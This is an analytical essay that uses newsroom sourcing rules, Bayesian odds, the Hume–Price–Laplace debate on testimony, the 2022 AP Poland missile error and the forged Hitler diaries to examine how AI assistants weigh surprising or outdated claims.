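# Newsroom verification rules as a model for how AI assistants treat implausible claims

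## How newsrooms check claims, and why surprising ones need more evidence

News organisations publish many things their own reporters did not see, so they depend on sources and have developed rules for deciding when a source is good enough. The rules cover how many sources a story needs, who may stay unnamed, how to word a claim the newsroom can't vouch for, and what to do after a mistake. Journalists call this work verification. Editors also ask for more evidence when a story is surprising, though they have written down very little of this practice.

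AI assistants such as ChatGPT face a version of the same task. They run on language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on an enormous amount of existing text. That training gives a model a lot of background evidence about the world, such as how physics works, which drugs interact badly, and who governs which country. A user may then make a claim that nearly all the relevant evidence contradicts, for example that foreign troops captured a head of state last night. The assistant can accept the claim, deny it, attribute it (repeat that somebody says so, without asserting it), hold (neither assert nor deny it for now), or check it.

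Anyone checking a claim can err by endorsing a false one (false acceptance) or rejecting a true one (false denial). Reducing one error tends to increase the other. An assistant that rejected everything unfamiliar, for example, would be very hard to fool but would also reject many true claims. Newsrooms have long dealt with this trade-off, which is the main reason to consider their rules as a model. The fit is imperfect because a newspaper that leaves out a story has not told anyone it is false, whereas an assistant that answers a direct question with "no, that didn't happen" has made a claim that needs support like any other.

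### What the rulebooks ask for

A source threshold is the number and kind of sources a newsroom requires before it states something as fact. The strictest written thresholds concern anonymous sources. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), the rulebook of the American news agency AP, lets reporters use anonymous material only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the report, and can't be obtained any other way. The source must also be reliable and "in a position to have direct knowledge". Under the 2006 wording, the source had only to be in a position to have "accurate information", so someone repeating what a well-placed colleague had told them could qualify.

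Before a story with an anonymous source goes to the desk, a news manager at AP must learn who the source is and vet the material. AP also "routinely seeks and requires more than one source when sourcing is anonymous", and stories "should be held while attempts are made to reach additional sources". AP makes an exception for an authoritative figure whose information is "so detailed that there is no question of its accuracy". Its standards editor, John Daniszewski, reminded staff of that exception in November 2022, after the agency wrongly reported that Russian missiles had struck Poland, as Bauder recounted in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (2022).

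Reuters' *Standards & Values* has a less strict general rule, "Two or more sources are better than one", but treats stories from a single anonymous source much as AP does. Reuters runs them only in exceptional cases, when it has "credible information from a trusted source with direct knowledge of the situation", and after a special authorisation procedure. At NPR, the American public radio network, only certain senior editors can approve an anonymous source, according to an NPR article carried by Michigan Public (2025). Those editors weigh the audience's interest in knowing where information came from against the harm the source would face for speaking, such as losing a job.

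Newsrooms take this care about names because named sources, as Reuters puts it, "are responsible for the information they provide". A source who lies under their own name risks consequences, and readers can form their own view of the source. Anonymity removes both checks, so the newsroom has to replace them, usually by making sure a manager knows the source's name and finding a second source who gives the same account.

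A second source helps only if it is independent, meaning that its errors don't share a cause with the errors of the first. Two officials who read the same mistaken memo count as one source. Under PBS's *Accuracy* standard, producers for the American public broadcaster normally need two or more "authoritative, independent sources" who speak on the record for a programme that carries breaking news or a controversial claim. To avoid the same problem, AP doesn't let its reporters treat a rival outlet's anonymously sourced report as confirmation. They have to try to get the material on the record or, at a minimum, confirm it themselves, and AP tells them, "We shouldn't hesitate to hold the story if we have any doubts."

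Newsrooms attribute a claim to its source when they find it worth reporting but cannot vouch for it. AP asks for attribution wherever something "could reasonably be disputed". The newsroom then asserts only that the source made the claim. "The ministry said the bridge had collapsed" is true if the ministry said so, even if the bridge is still standing. This makes attribution useful, but a hurried reader may still come away believing the bridge collapsed. AP partly addresses this by requiring a description that shows why the source is credible, and it does not allow a bare "a source said".

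A newsroom that holds a story loses time and sometimes the scoop. Reuters generally accepts this ("It's better to be late than wrong") but makes an exception for some market rumours. A rumour can move a financial market whether or not it is true, and readers then need to know why prices are jumping. Reuters reporters try to confirm or disprove the rumour, but in exceptional circumstances the agency may report it before they have done either.

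When a false claim gets published, AP's policy is to label the correction a "correction" and avoid euphemisms such as "recasts" or "fixes". AP also asks subscribers who ran the error to run the correction. An assistant has no obvious equivalent of that last step, because its wrong answer is in a private conversation that the user may never reopen.

Newsrooms tighten these rules mostly when a source is anonymous. They also tighten them when a claim could do harm. PBS producers must take "the highest level of care" in verifying information, above all when it involves accusations of wrongdoing. Likely disputes matter too, since PBS's two-source rule and AP's attribution rule both depend on whether people would contest the claim. None of these conditions depends on how surprising a claim is. A report that a minister took bribes may be highly controversial without being very surprising, while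 the rediscovery of a frog thought to be extinct would surprise zoologists without causing controversy.

Reuters comes closest to a written rule that surprising claims need more checking. In its advice on unnamed sources, it tells reporters: "Use your common sense. If it sounds wrong, check further." PBS similarly warns producers not to take interviewees' assertions on trust when those assertions are "contentious or otherwise questionable". Neither instruction specifies how much more checking is needed. The Reuters advice, for example, doesn't specify whether a third source would be enough or whether the second should be of a different kind.

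Newsrooms handle the rest by custom. *Verification Fundamentals*, a chapter in a handbook for journalists and emergency responders, gives no fixed steps because the "path to verification can vary with each fact". It centres on one question: "How do you know that?" An experienced editor will presumably press that question harder when a claim needs stronger support. This works well enough when such an editor is present, but anyone who wants an assistant to behave the same way has to spell out the custom, including how much more evidence a surprising claim needs and whether every kind of surprise should count. Probability theory gives a fairly exact answer to both questions.

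### The arithmetic of a surprising claim

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. The prior is the probability given to a claim before the new evidence comes in, and the likelihood ratio measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose background evidence puts the odds that a claim is true at 1 to 10,000. Each available source is a good one, with a likelihood ratio of 100, meaning it would be 100 times more likely to report the event if it had happened than if it hadn't. The odds then run as follows.

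| Independent sources | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| one | 1 to 100 | about 1% |
| two | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| three | 100 to 1 | about 99% |

An ordinary claim that starts at even odds reaches 100 to 1 after a single source of this quality, while the surprising claim needs three. So editors have a sound reason to ask for more evidence, and the formula shows that they need enough to cancel the difference in the priors. It also shows the problem with flatly denying a claim when only some of that evidence has arrived. After one source the surprising claim is still very probably false, but an assistant that flatly denied every such claim would be wrong about once in a hundred times. After two sources, it would be wrong half the time.

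Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources are independent. If the second outlet copied the first, it would have printed the same thing whether or not the event happened, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A second source that, working alone, would always report a real event and would report a false one 1% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 100. A one-in-ten chance that it copied the first report lowers that ratio to about 9, and an even chance lowers it to about 2. This is why AP's insistence on its own confirmation matters more than the number of outlets carrying a story, and why a page of search results that all rewrite one wire story should raise an assistant's confidence hardly more than the wire story did.

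The other newsroom rules affect different parts of the same calculation. Anonymity lowers the likelihood ratio, because a source who can't be held to account is more likely to say something false. Surprise lowers the prior. Potential harm raises the odds an editor should require before publishing. If printing a false accusation would be fifty times as bad as withholding a true one, the editor needs odds better than 50 to 1, which in the table above means waiting for the third source. A rulebook that sets stricter standards for anonymous sources and harmful claims but never mentions surprising ones therefore leaves editors to account for the prior themselves.

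### Hume's maxim and the lottery

Less probable events do not always take more testimony to establish, although in the eighteenth century David Hume argued roughly that they do.

People were calculating the strength of testimony before Hume wrote. An anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*, calculates that if one reporter gives five-sixths of certainty, two who agree give 35/36 and three give 215/216. The calculation assumes that the reporters' failures are independent and ignores how unlikely the story was to begin with.

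In "Of Miracles", Hume argues that we trust witnesses because experience shows that people usually report things correctly. We trust the laws of nature because of experience too, and that experience has no exceptions. A report of a miracle sets the two against each other. When somebody tells Hume that he saw a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness is lying or has been deceived, or that the event happened, and he will "always reject the greater miracle". He concludes that testimony can establish a miracle only if its being false would be more miraculous than the event itself.

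Richard Price, a minister and an early user of Bayes' methods, thought Hume's rule failed even for events far less extraordinary than miracles. He pointed out that newspapers mostly report uncommon events. Suppose a paper gets such stories right two times in three and prints nine of them, including a person alive in his hundredth year, another killed by lightning, and a woman who gave birth to triplets. Each event is much rarer than an error in the paper, so by Hume's rule a reader should reject all nine stories, although at that rate six are true. Price then took "a higher case", the drawing of a lottery. The chance that the tickets would be drawn in exactly the reported order is too small to imagine, but everybody believes even the most ordinary report of it.

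Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets and a newspaper prints the right winning number 99 times in 100. The chance of a misprint is one in a hundred, while the chance of any particular number winning is one in ten million. A reader who compared these chances, as Hume's maxim requires, would disbelieve the paper at every draw, whatever number it printed, and would be wrong 99 times in 100.

Price's explanation was that "improbabilities as such do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth". A witness does see a rare thing as easily as a common one, but that doesn't explain why the lottery report is so convincing. Pierre Simon Laplace's 1814 essay on probability, which Earman also reprints, supplies the missing step.

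Laplace imagines a witness who lies one time in ten and reports that number 79 was drawn from an urn of a thousand numbers. The chance that 79 was drawn (1 in 1,000) and the witness told the truth (9 in 10) is 9 in 10,000. The chance that another number was drawn (999 in 1,000), the witness lied (1 in 10), and he picked 79 from the 999 wrong numbers (1 in 999) is 1 in 10,000. The report is therefore nine times as likely to be true as false, so the probability that 79 was drawn is 9/10, exactly the witness's ordinary reliability. The improbability of drawing 79 doesn't lower this figure, because a lying witness was just as unlikely to name 79.

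He then changes the urn to hold 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness says the ball drawn was white. The prior is still 1 in 1,000, but a witness who sees a black ball and lies about its color can only say it was white.

| What the witness reports | Chance of a true report | Chance of this false report | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, with no reason to prefer it | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
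| Number 79, when a stake makes him choose it in one lie out of nine | 9 in 10,000 | 111 in 10,000 | 7.5% |
| The one white ball among 999 black | 9 in 10,000 | 999 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Although all three events are equally improbable and the witness lies equally often in each case, the credibility of the report ranges from 90% to under 1%.

This counts against Price as well as Hume. Price had claimed that if a witness errs one time in ten, any report he makes of something he could plainly see has nine-to-one odds of being true. One of his examples was a black ball drawn from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Laplace's method gives that report odds of 1 to 11. Price had confused how often the witness is right with how often reports *of this event* are right. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, finds that both sides of the dispute assume a kind of testimony has a fixed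 force whatever event it reports.

Millican credits Hume with the important insight that base rates matter. Hume's maxim gives the right answer for a yes/no medical test, which can be wrong in only one way, and people do misread positive results when they ignore how rare a disease is. But Millican shows that the maxim is off by a factor of three in a draw with four possible outcomes, because an error can take three forms, and that it fails badly in a full lottery. In his repaired version, testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report *of that very event*, supposing it didn't happen, would be even less probable. Millican admits that this is weaker than what Hume wanted. It can't be used to dismiss a report in advance, and the reader has to find out how reports of that kind go wrong.

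Improbability alone therefore doesn't determine how many sources a claim needs. When an assistant reads that a small town has elected a particular person mayor, the claim is like number 79. The event was unlikely in advance, but an error was also unlikely to produce that particular name, so a single decent report is plenty. A report that a famous actor has died is closer to the white ball, because people often invent that story and a hoaxer doesn't have to pick it from thousands of alternatives.

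Price wrote that if people read that number 1,500 was the first drawn in a lottery, they would believe it at once, but if they read that it was number 1, they would hesitate, though the two are equally probable. He also imagined a man who claims that the numbers drawn together were his own age, the day of the month and the year. We would scarcely believe him, but if he only passed on the numbers and the listener noticed the coincidence, his story would be as credible as any other. A surprising story is suspect because surprise gives people a motive to tell it. Hume makes a similar point in the second half of his essay, where he blames the love of "surprize and wonder" for the spread of miracle stories. So the two men agree on more than their argument suggests. Their shared point, that people are more likely to invent or spread a false story if it is striking, is probably the best defence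 of the editor's custom of asking for more evidence.

Earman, who thinks Hume's essay is a failure, says any account of evidence must allow that testimony *could* establish that someone walked on water or that a UFO landed. It should also conclude that in most actual cases such reports deserve little credit. An AI assistant needs both properties, or it will either deny true news however good the reporting is or believe anything someone types.

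### Background that goes out of date

Everything so far takes the prior as given. For an assistant the prior is often where the trouble starts.

Price borrowed John Locke's story of a king of Siam who refused to believe that water in Europe froze in the cold. Hume defends an Indian prince who similarly doubted reports of frost, arguing that he reasoned justly because nothing in his experience resembled it. But Hume adds in a note that people who have never seen water in Muscovy (an old name for Russia) in winter "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there. Millican observes that the example is a problem for Hume, because a rule that excuses the prince seems to prevent anyone from learning of a new phenomenon from reports. Price more usefully explains that experience is poor evidence once the circumstances change, and all of the king's ample evidence came from warm places.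 Price adds that nature need not be the same in all ages, just as it is not the same in all climates.

Price needed this remark to make room for miracles, and it is doubtful when applied to physics, but it is plainly right about who holds an office. Some background evidence is stable. The objection to a claimed perpetual motion machine is the same this year as it was a century ago, and the odds against the claim can stay at 10,000 to 1 or far worse. Other background evidence describes things that people change, such as who runs a company, which drugs a regulator has approved, or whether two countries are at war. That evidence gets weaker as it ages, even if it was accurate when written.

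Allowing for the age of information can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an office changes hands every five years on average, at irregular times, and a reader's information about it is two years old. The chance that a new person holds the office is then about one in three, or odds of 1 to 2. One source with a likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds of a change to 50 to 1. (The source will name a particular successor, who may have been an unlikely choice, but the lottery reasoning applies because a false report could have named any number of people.) If the reader had treated the old information as stable and started at odds of 1 to 10,000, the same evidence would leave them about 99% sure that nothing had changed.

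Language models are especially prone to this mistake because of how developers build them. Their training text contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff, but people keep using the models for months or years after that date. Coverage of the period just before the cutoff is also thin, because much of what people write about an event appears well after it. A trained model has no built-in way to track the date, so it has to guess how old its information is unless the developer's software puts today's date into the input. ChatGPT made this mistake when it denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The news was true, but it seemed absurd because the model's background information was out of date.

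The quantity of training text makes a model's older information look more reliable than it is. A model may have learned from a hundred thousand pages that name the same person as president. Those pages are strong evidence of who was president when they appeared. They count for little more than a single page of the same age as evidence of who is president now, because they would all be wrong for the same reason if the president had changed since. Copies of a single news report have the same weakness on a smaller scale.

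Whether two reports conflict also depends on their dates. Laplace discusses two witnesses, one who saw a man dead two weeks ago and one who saw the same man in full health yesterday. Each report is unremarkable alone, but together they imply a resurrection. If the man was instead seen healthy two weeks ago and dead yesterday, the reports describe nothing extraordinary. An assistant that compares what it learned in training with what it reads today can mistake an ordinary sequence of events for an impossibility if it loses track of which came first.

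The usual remedy is retrieval, in which software fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Retrieval lets an assistant check claims against outside sources, much as a reporter does by telephone, and it makes Reuters' advice to check further easy to follow, since a search takes seconds. It works best for outdated background information, which a current page can simply replace. It doesn't establish how reliable that page is. The fetched text may be a hoax or the fifth rewrite of one mistaken story, and the model still has to weigh it against the information it already has. The software or the model also has to decide to search, and a model with high confidence in an outdated fact may not do so.

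## The Associated Press report of Russian missiles in Poland, 2022

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022, Russia was hitting Ukraine's power grid with its largest missile barrage of the war up to then. At about 3:40 p.m., an explosion killed two people outside Przewodów, a Polish farming village about 6 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, according to the Polish foreign ministry, cited in Polskie Radio's *AP fires reporter over Poland missile incident story* (2022). Almost four hours later, AP sent out an alert blaming Russian missiles. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all, so readers had reason to fear a much wider war. But the missile had most likely come from Ukraine's air defences, which were firing at the Russian barrage.

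### Nine minutes on Slack

AP's editors approved the alert on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs the exchange from their messages. At 1:32 p.m. Eastern time (7:32 p.m. in Poland), the national security reporter James LaPorta passed on a tip from a senior American intelligence official. He described the official as "vetted by Ron Nixon", who was AP's vice president for news and investigations. The tip read, "yes, Russian missiles crossed into Poland." LaPorta added that at least two people were dead "from initial reports" and that missiles had also entered Moldova.

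Lisa Leff, an editor on the European desk, immediately asked whether AP could send an alert on that basis, "or would we need confirmation from another source and/or Poland?" LaPorta replied that the call was above his pay grade. Zeina Karam, the deputy European news editor, answered, "Yes should be ok I see source vetted", according to *AP's Internal Messages Show What Led To Retracted Missile Story* (2022), Media Confidential's repost of a New York Post article. The Washington Post also saw the messages. Its article, which the Institute of Mass Information, a Ukrainian media group, reposted as *Associated Press reporter fired over erroneous story on Russian attack*, quotes an unnamed editor who "would vote" for an alert and wrote, "I can't imagine a U.S. intelligence official would be wrong on this."

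Leff also asked LaPorta to write a story. LaPorta said he was at a doctor's appointment and had already passed along everything he knew. Karam decided to publish, and the alert went out at 1:41. It attributed the claim to "a senior U.S. intelligence official" and noted that the Polish government had not confirmed it.

Nixon had not vetted the tip. He had approved the same source for earlier stories, but he knew nothing about this one.

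### How the claim spread, and how long it lasted

Thousands of news outlets receive AP's alerts. The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*, a reprint from the Washington Post, reports that Reuters repeated this one, citing AP. Minutes after the alert, Fox News also cited a "senior U.S. official", and its viewers could not tell whether this was AP's source or a second person. On the CBS evening news, a reporter stressed that the missiles could have been Russian or Ukrainian, but CBS tweeted his report with the words "RUSSIAN MISSILE STRIKE".

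American officials were much less sure. At a briefing that afternoon, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Press Secretary Air Force Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera* (2022), Ryder said he had no information to corroborate the reports. AP's own Pentagon correspondent asked him whether they were believable. A reporter from the Economist asked whether Ukrainian air defences might have been involved, so the correct explanation had been raised within hours of the alert. In *Statement by National Security Council Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2022), Watson said the White House could not confirm "the reports or any of the details" either.

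AP kept updating its story during the day, and some of the updates made the mistake look better supported. It added Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's accusation against Russia, as Bauder notes. It also added that "a second person" had described apparent Russian missiles striking a site about 15 miles from the border. That line still appears in PBS NewsHour's *State Department speaks on reports of Russian missiles hitting Poland* (2022). Fifteen miles is 24 kilometres, four times the distance the Polish authorities gave. Keys (2022) notes in *Associated Press fires reporter over Russian missile story* that AP did not say how this person was connected to the events.

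Overnight, three US officials told AP that preliminary assessments pointed to a Ukrainian missile fired at an incoming Russian one. President Biden said the trajectory made it "unlikely" that the missile had been fired from Russia (Kim, Miller and Balsamo, 2022, *Biden says it is 'unlikely' missile that killed 2 in Poland was*). Shortly after midnight Eastern time, AP warned newsrooms that the new assessment contradicted its original article. That afternoon it replaced the article with *Correction* (Associated Press, 2022), in which it admitted that it had "reported erroneously" and said the missiles were Russian-made and most likely fired by Ukraine.

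### Why one official seemed to be enough

A senior intelligence official could reasonably count as the authoritative figure that AP's single-source exception requires. But the exception also requires detailed information, and the tip had almost none. The message didn't include the launch site, the type or number of missiles, or how the official knew. Polish media were reporting the same two deaths, so even the death toll may have come from those reports.

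The Daily Beast's *AP Fires Reporter Behind Retracted 'Russian Missiles' Story* also concludes that the exception did not apply, on the grounds that AP had to retract the report. That reasoning relies on hindsight, since even a detailed account from a well-placed official can turn out to be wrong. The better reason is that at 1:41 the editors had a few-line message from a reporter who had just told them he knew nothing more.

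Nothing in the published messages suggests that anyone checked whether the tip was detailed enough to meet the exception. The editors seem to have relied on the source's rank and on the word "vetted". Vetting can mean confirming a source's identity, checking the source's track record, or examining the new claim itself. Nixon's earlier approvals covered the source's identity and perhaps the track record, but Karam took them to cover the new claim as well. Outside the Beltway's *AP Fires Reporter For Reporting* points out that AP would still have had only one source even if Nixon had spoken to the official that afternoon.

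A source's rank is evidence, because a senior intelligence official has access to information that most people lack. AP sources told Semafor they did not think the tip was deliberate misinformation, and it may well have accurately described what senior officials believed at the time. But an official in Washington learns about an explosion in a Polish village from other people's reports. Early reports are often wrong, and seniority does little to correct them.

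The words "Russian missiles" were also weak evidence of who had fired. Ukraine still had Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence missiles, and a Ukrainian official claimed that 70 Russian missiles had been shot down that day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland* (2022). If that is roughly right, Ukraine fired many interceptors. Suppose early reports would have blamed Russian missiles nine times in ten if Russia had fired and six times in ten if Ukraine had. The statement from the AP's official source would then favour Russia over Ukraine by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, however honest and senior the source was. It was much better evidence that a missile had landed and killed people, which was true.

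The editors may not have found the claim very surprising. Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, some at targets in the west, and one could easily have strayed over the border. A deliberate attack on Poland would have been far more surprising, but the alert did not distinguish between the two, and many readers took it to mean a deliberate attack.

### The cost of waiting

AP would probably have lost its lead if it had waited an hour. Bauder writes that AP is believed to have been the first news organisation outside Poland to report the strike. The delay would have done readers little harm, since NATO governments have their own radar and intelligence and don't depend on a news alert to learn that a member has been attacked. The public does deserve to know quickly if a war may be starting, and AP could have accurately reported at 1:41 that an explosion had killed two people in Poland,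 according to Polish media, that Poland's leaders were holding an emergency meeting, and that nobody had established the cause.

So AP had to decide whether to publish one additional claim, that Russian missiles were responsible. If the claim was true, publishing it at once would gain AP perhaps an hour or a few hours. If it was false, AP would be wrongly blaming a nuclear power for deaths in a NATO country. Because an error could do so much harm, the claim needed stronger support than almost anything else AP might print that day. Semafor found no indication in the messages that the editors considered the geopolitical consequences. LaPorta did wonder on Slack whether the strike would trigger Article 5, NATO's mutual-defence clause, but by then he had left the decision to others.

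### What attribution could repair

Outside the Beltway defends the alert as literally accurate, because a senior official had said what AP reported. That is right on a strict reading, and the attribution did some good. It showed other newsrooms that the claim came from one unnamed official, and it let AP tell readers exactly which earlier statement was in doubt when three officials contradicted the claim overnight.

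AP wrote in its correction that it had reported erroneously, not that it had been right to quote an official who turned out to be wrong. That seems fair, since a news agency that sends an urgent alert implies that it has good reason to believe its source. Readers could not judge this source because AP told them only the official's rank. The first version even left out the reason for anonymity, which AP's policy requires it to give.

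Other outlets also dropped or changed the attribution as they shortened the story. The CBS tweet presented a Russian strike as fact. PBS NewsHour's *Pentagon addresses report that Russian missiles killed 2 in Poland* (2022) at first carried a headline saying that the Pentagon had confirmed the attack, when the Pentagon had said it could not confirm it. PBS corrected the headline, which had presented an unnamed official's tip as government confirmation.

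### Whether the rule, the exception or the speed was to blame

AP maintained that its rules were sound and its staff had broken them. Two points support AP. LaPorta's reference to Nixon violated a policy that requires vetting every time, and Semafor found no sign that the editors sought a second source. But Leff raised the second-source rule within moments and asked the question it was meant to prompt, so the rule was not quite ignored. She got an answer about vetting, a different requirement, and the editors treated that answer as settling the matter.

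The exception's loose wording could explain why the answer sounded acceptable. "No question of its accuracy" describes an editor's state of mind as much as the evidence, and an editor who can't imagine the official being wrong has no question. The requirement of detail is meant to guard against that, but it doesn't specify how much detail is enough or who decides. Even so, the exception can't be the main cause of the error, because the tip failed it on any ordinary reading. Abolishing it might not have prevented the error either, since two or even four sources could have satisfied a strict rule about numbers and still been wrong. AP found its "second person" later that day, and Ukrainian officials were ready to blame Russia by name. Their foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, dismissed the suggestion of a Ukrainian air-defence missile as a Russian "conspiracy theory", according to Responsible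 Statecraft (2022).

Speed clearly mattered in the first nine minutes. A phone call to Nixon would have exposed the misunderstanding, and a call to the official might have revealed how little supported the tip. But haste doesn't explain why the original claim then stood for more than ten hours before AP warned newsrooms about it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department all declined to confirm it. Once AP had published, the staff adding to the story seem to have treated the official's claim as established, and they readily added new material that agreed with it.

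The most convincing explanation is that the editors treated approval of a person as a substitute for checking the claim. They were in too much of a hurry to notice, and the exception gave them a precedent for relying on one important source. As AP said, they failed to apply the rule, but a stern reminder about it would not necessarily prevent the same mistake.

### What AP did next

AP suspended LaPorta on Thursday, 17 November, and fired him the following Monday. A spokesperson said that AP did not base such decisions on "isolated incidents", but did not describe any other incidents. AP first said it did not expect to discipline the editors, but a day later it reported other disciplinary action without giving details. In 2013, AP fired two editors along with the reporter after retracting a report that a politician had lied to a federal investigator, according to The Daily Beast.

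AP's executive editor, Julie Pace, announced a review of the story and how it reached the wire, and said AP had to make sure its policies and training were right. AP's most specific diagnosis came from its standards editor, John Daniszewski, who warned in his reminder to staff that the rules "can become muddled" when a reporter puts anonymous material straight into a Slack channel. In a busy channel, a short note about a source can look like a manager's approval to people who missed the earlier conversation.

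AP kept the exception after the 2022 report, and its wording in the Associated Press' *AP News Values and Principles* (2024) is the same as in AP's rules of January 2009. A later copy of the standards page, the Associated Press' *Telling the Story*, tells editors to release anonymous material "only after they are assured" that a manager has vetted it. Karam thought she had that assurance. A rule requiring her to hear from the manager directly would have been harder to satisfy by mistake. AP may have changed its training or its handling of Slack in ways these public texts would not show.

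The 2009 rules told reporters to ask how an anonymous source knows the information is accurate, but nobody seems to have done so in this case. An AI assistant that gives extra weight to authoritative sources needs to ask the same thing about each claim. A list of trusted websites, much like the words "vetted by Ron Nixon", records a judgment about a source's past and can't establish what that source knows about an explosion four hours ago. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and reject a claim because its source has a poor record. Russia's defence ministry had little credibility and would have denied the strike either way, so its denial was weak evidence, but it was right that Russia had not hit Poland.

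An assistant searching the web that evening would have found reports from AP, Reuters, CBS and PBS. These are normally good sources, but much of what they published traced back to one official, and nobody had described the basis for that official's claim. The assistant should have reported the explosion and the two deaths, attributed the accusation against Russia to the official, and told the user that the Pentagon could not confirm it and that it was not yet known who had fired the missile.

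## The forged Hitler diaries, 1983

In April 1983 the West German magazine Stern announced that it had sixty or so volumes of Adolf Hitler's diaries. Stern had more than two years to check them and used experts from three countries, whereas AP's editors had one source and took nine minutes. Stern's reporter Gerd Heidemann had bought the volumes from Konrad Kujau, a Stuttgart dealer in Nazi memorabilia who claimed to get them from East Germany but had written them all himself. Stern's parent company, Gruner and Jahr, paid 9.3 million marks for them, almost $4 million, and Heidemann secretly kept a large share of the money.

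In *Selling Hitler*, Harris reconstructs the affair from interviews, trial evidence and Stern's internal inquiry. By his account, those in charge at Stern never seriously considered that the diaries might be fake and wanted just enough authentication to silence critics after publication.

### The case against a diary

Hitler disliked writing by hand and had almost given it up after 1933. Neither archive documents nor his staff's recollections mentioned a diary. According to Time's *Hitler's Diaries*, James O'Donnell, who had written a book about Hitler's last days, thought Hitler could not have kept one without his secretaries, valets and military assistants knowing. Forgeries were also common. The New York autograph dealer Charles Hamilton saw about a dozen fake Hitler documents a year, and in 1968 the Sunday Times had paid £60,000 towards Mussolini diaries forged by an Italian mother and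 daughter.

Stern traced the diaries to an aircraft that crashed near Dresden in April 1945 while carrying trunks from Hitler's bunker. Hitler's pilot later recalled Hitler's distress at losing private archives he had meant for posterity, and Heidemann found the crew's graves. The crash explained how unknown papers might have survived, but not why nobody had seen Hitler writing a diary. It was also weak evidence for these volumes, since the graves would be there whether the diaries were real or forged, and any forger could read the pilot's memoirs.

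Heidemann dealt with specific objections in a similar way. He read some entries to Wilhelm Mohnke, a former SS general, who told him that Hitler's bodyguard regiment had not yet occupied the barracks Hitler was supposedly visiting. Mohnke added that the diary used a name the regiment was given only later. Heidemann suggested that Hitler had written down what he planned to do. That might explain an entry about a visit, but it could hardly explain the use of a name that did not yet exist.

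### Three handwriting reports

In April 1982 Thomas Walde, the head of Stern's history department, began sending samples to handwriting examiners. To protect the scoop, Stern cut a single page from a volume about Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy, who flew to Britain in 1941. The page contained a draft of the Nazi party's statement about the flight. Walde added other papers that Kujau had supplied, including a telegram to Admiral Horthy, the ruler of Hungary. He did not tell the examiners that they were authenticating diaries.

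Handwriting examiners compare a questioned document with samples by a known writer, so the result depends on who really wrote the samples. Some of Stern's samples came from the German Federal Archives. Four others, a note promoting General von Kleist and three signed photographs of Hitler, came from Heidemann's collection, and Kujau had forged them all. Neither the police nor Stern's inquiry concluded that Heidemann had planted them. Walde and a colleague had asked him for samples and then failed to keep them separate from the archive's samples.

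| Examiner and date of report | Questioned documents | Comparison samples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordway Hilton, United States, 11 May 1982 | Hess page, Horthy telegram | Three photocopies from the archives, four Kujau forgeries | Hitler wrote both |
| Huebner, Rhineland-Palatinate police, 25 May | Photocopy of the Hess page, three other papers | Five originals from the archives | Three almost certainly genuine, the Hess page "highly probable" |
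| Max Frei-Sulzer, Switzerland, 11 June | Hess page, Horthy telegram | Material from the archives, the same four forgeries | No doubt that Hitler wrote both |

Hilton, who could not read German, came close to discovering the problem. Under a microscope, he saw that the cross-stroke of the "A" in "Adolf" slanted downward in the archive's photocopies but was horizontal in Heidemann's originals. He dismissed the difference because signatures change over time and the originals bore later dates. In his report, he then justified the signature on the Horthy telegram because it resembled those on the photographs and the Kleist note. The signatures matched because Kujau had written all of them.

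Huebner's comparison samples were all genuine, so his mistake needs a different explanation. Harris suggests that Huebner was in a hurry and had too little writing to examine. Kujau also wrote fluently, without the tremors that give away a slow copyist. So all three examiners relied on a method that a practised forger tries to defeat, and they applied it only to papers that Stern had chosen for them.

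### What three confirmations were worth

Recent research gives a rough idea of the value of a handwriting match. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, gave 86 practising examiners pairs of samples from the same writer or from different writers. The examiners answered "written by the known writer" for 54.0% of the same-writer pairs and 3.1% of the different-writer pairs, a likelihood ratio of about 17. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, argues that the error rate should exclude inconclusive answers. That raises it to 3.6% but would lower the ratio only slightly.

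Suppose the odds that a newly discovered Hitler diary is genuine start at 1 to 1,000. Three independent matches would multiply those odds by about 5,300, so the diary would probably be genuine. Now suppose that if the diary is forged, there is a one-in-ten chance that a shared fault, such as forged comparison samples, makes it look genuine to every examiner.

| Examiners who report a match | Combined likelihood ratio if independent | With a one-in-ten chance of a shared fault |
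|---|---|---|
| one | 17 | 6.6 |
| two | 303 | 9.7 |
| three | about 5,300 | 10.0 |

With that one-in-ten risk, three matches are worth less than one independent match, and more examiners could never raise the ratio above about 10. The odds would still be 100 to 1 against the diary being genuine. A risk of that size was plausible for Stern, because some of the samples came from the reporter who was buying the diaries, and he bought other Hitler relics from the same dealer.

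Because the shared fault had occurred, Hilton and Frei-Sulzer were about as likely to report a match for a Kujau forgery as for a real Hitler document, so their reports had likelihood ratios close to 1. Huebner's report had a higher ratio, but probably much less than 17, because Hicklin and colleagues did not test deliberate forgeries. If he would have passed a fluent forgery half as often as a genuine document, his ratio was 2. Together, the three reports would then improve the odds only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, roughly the effect of one weak confirmation.

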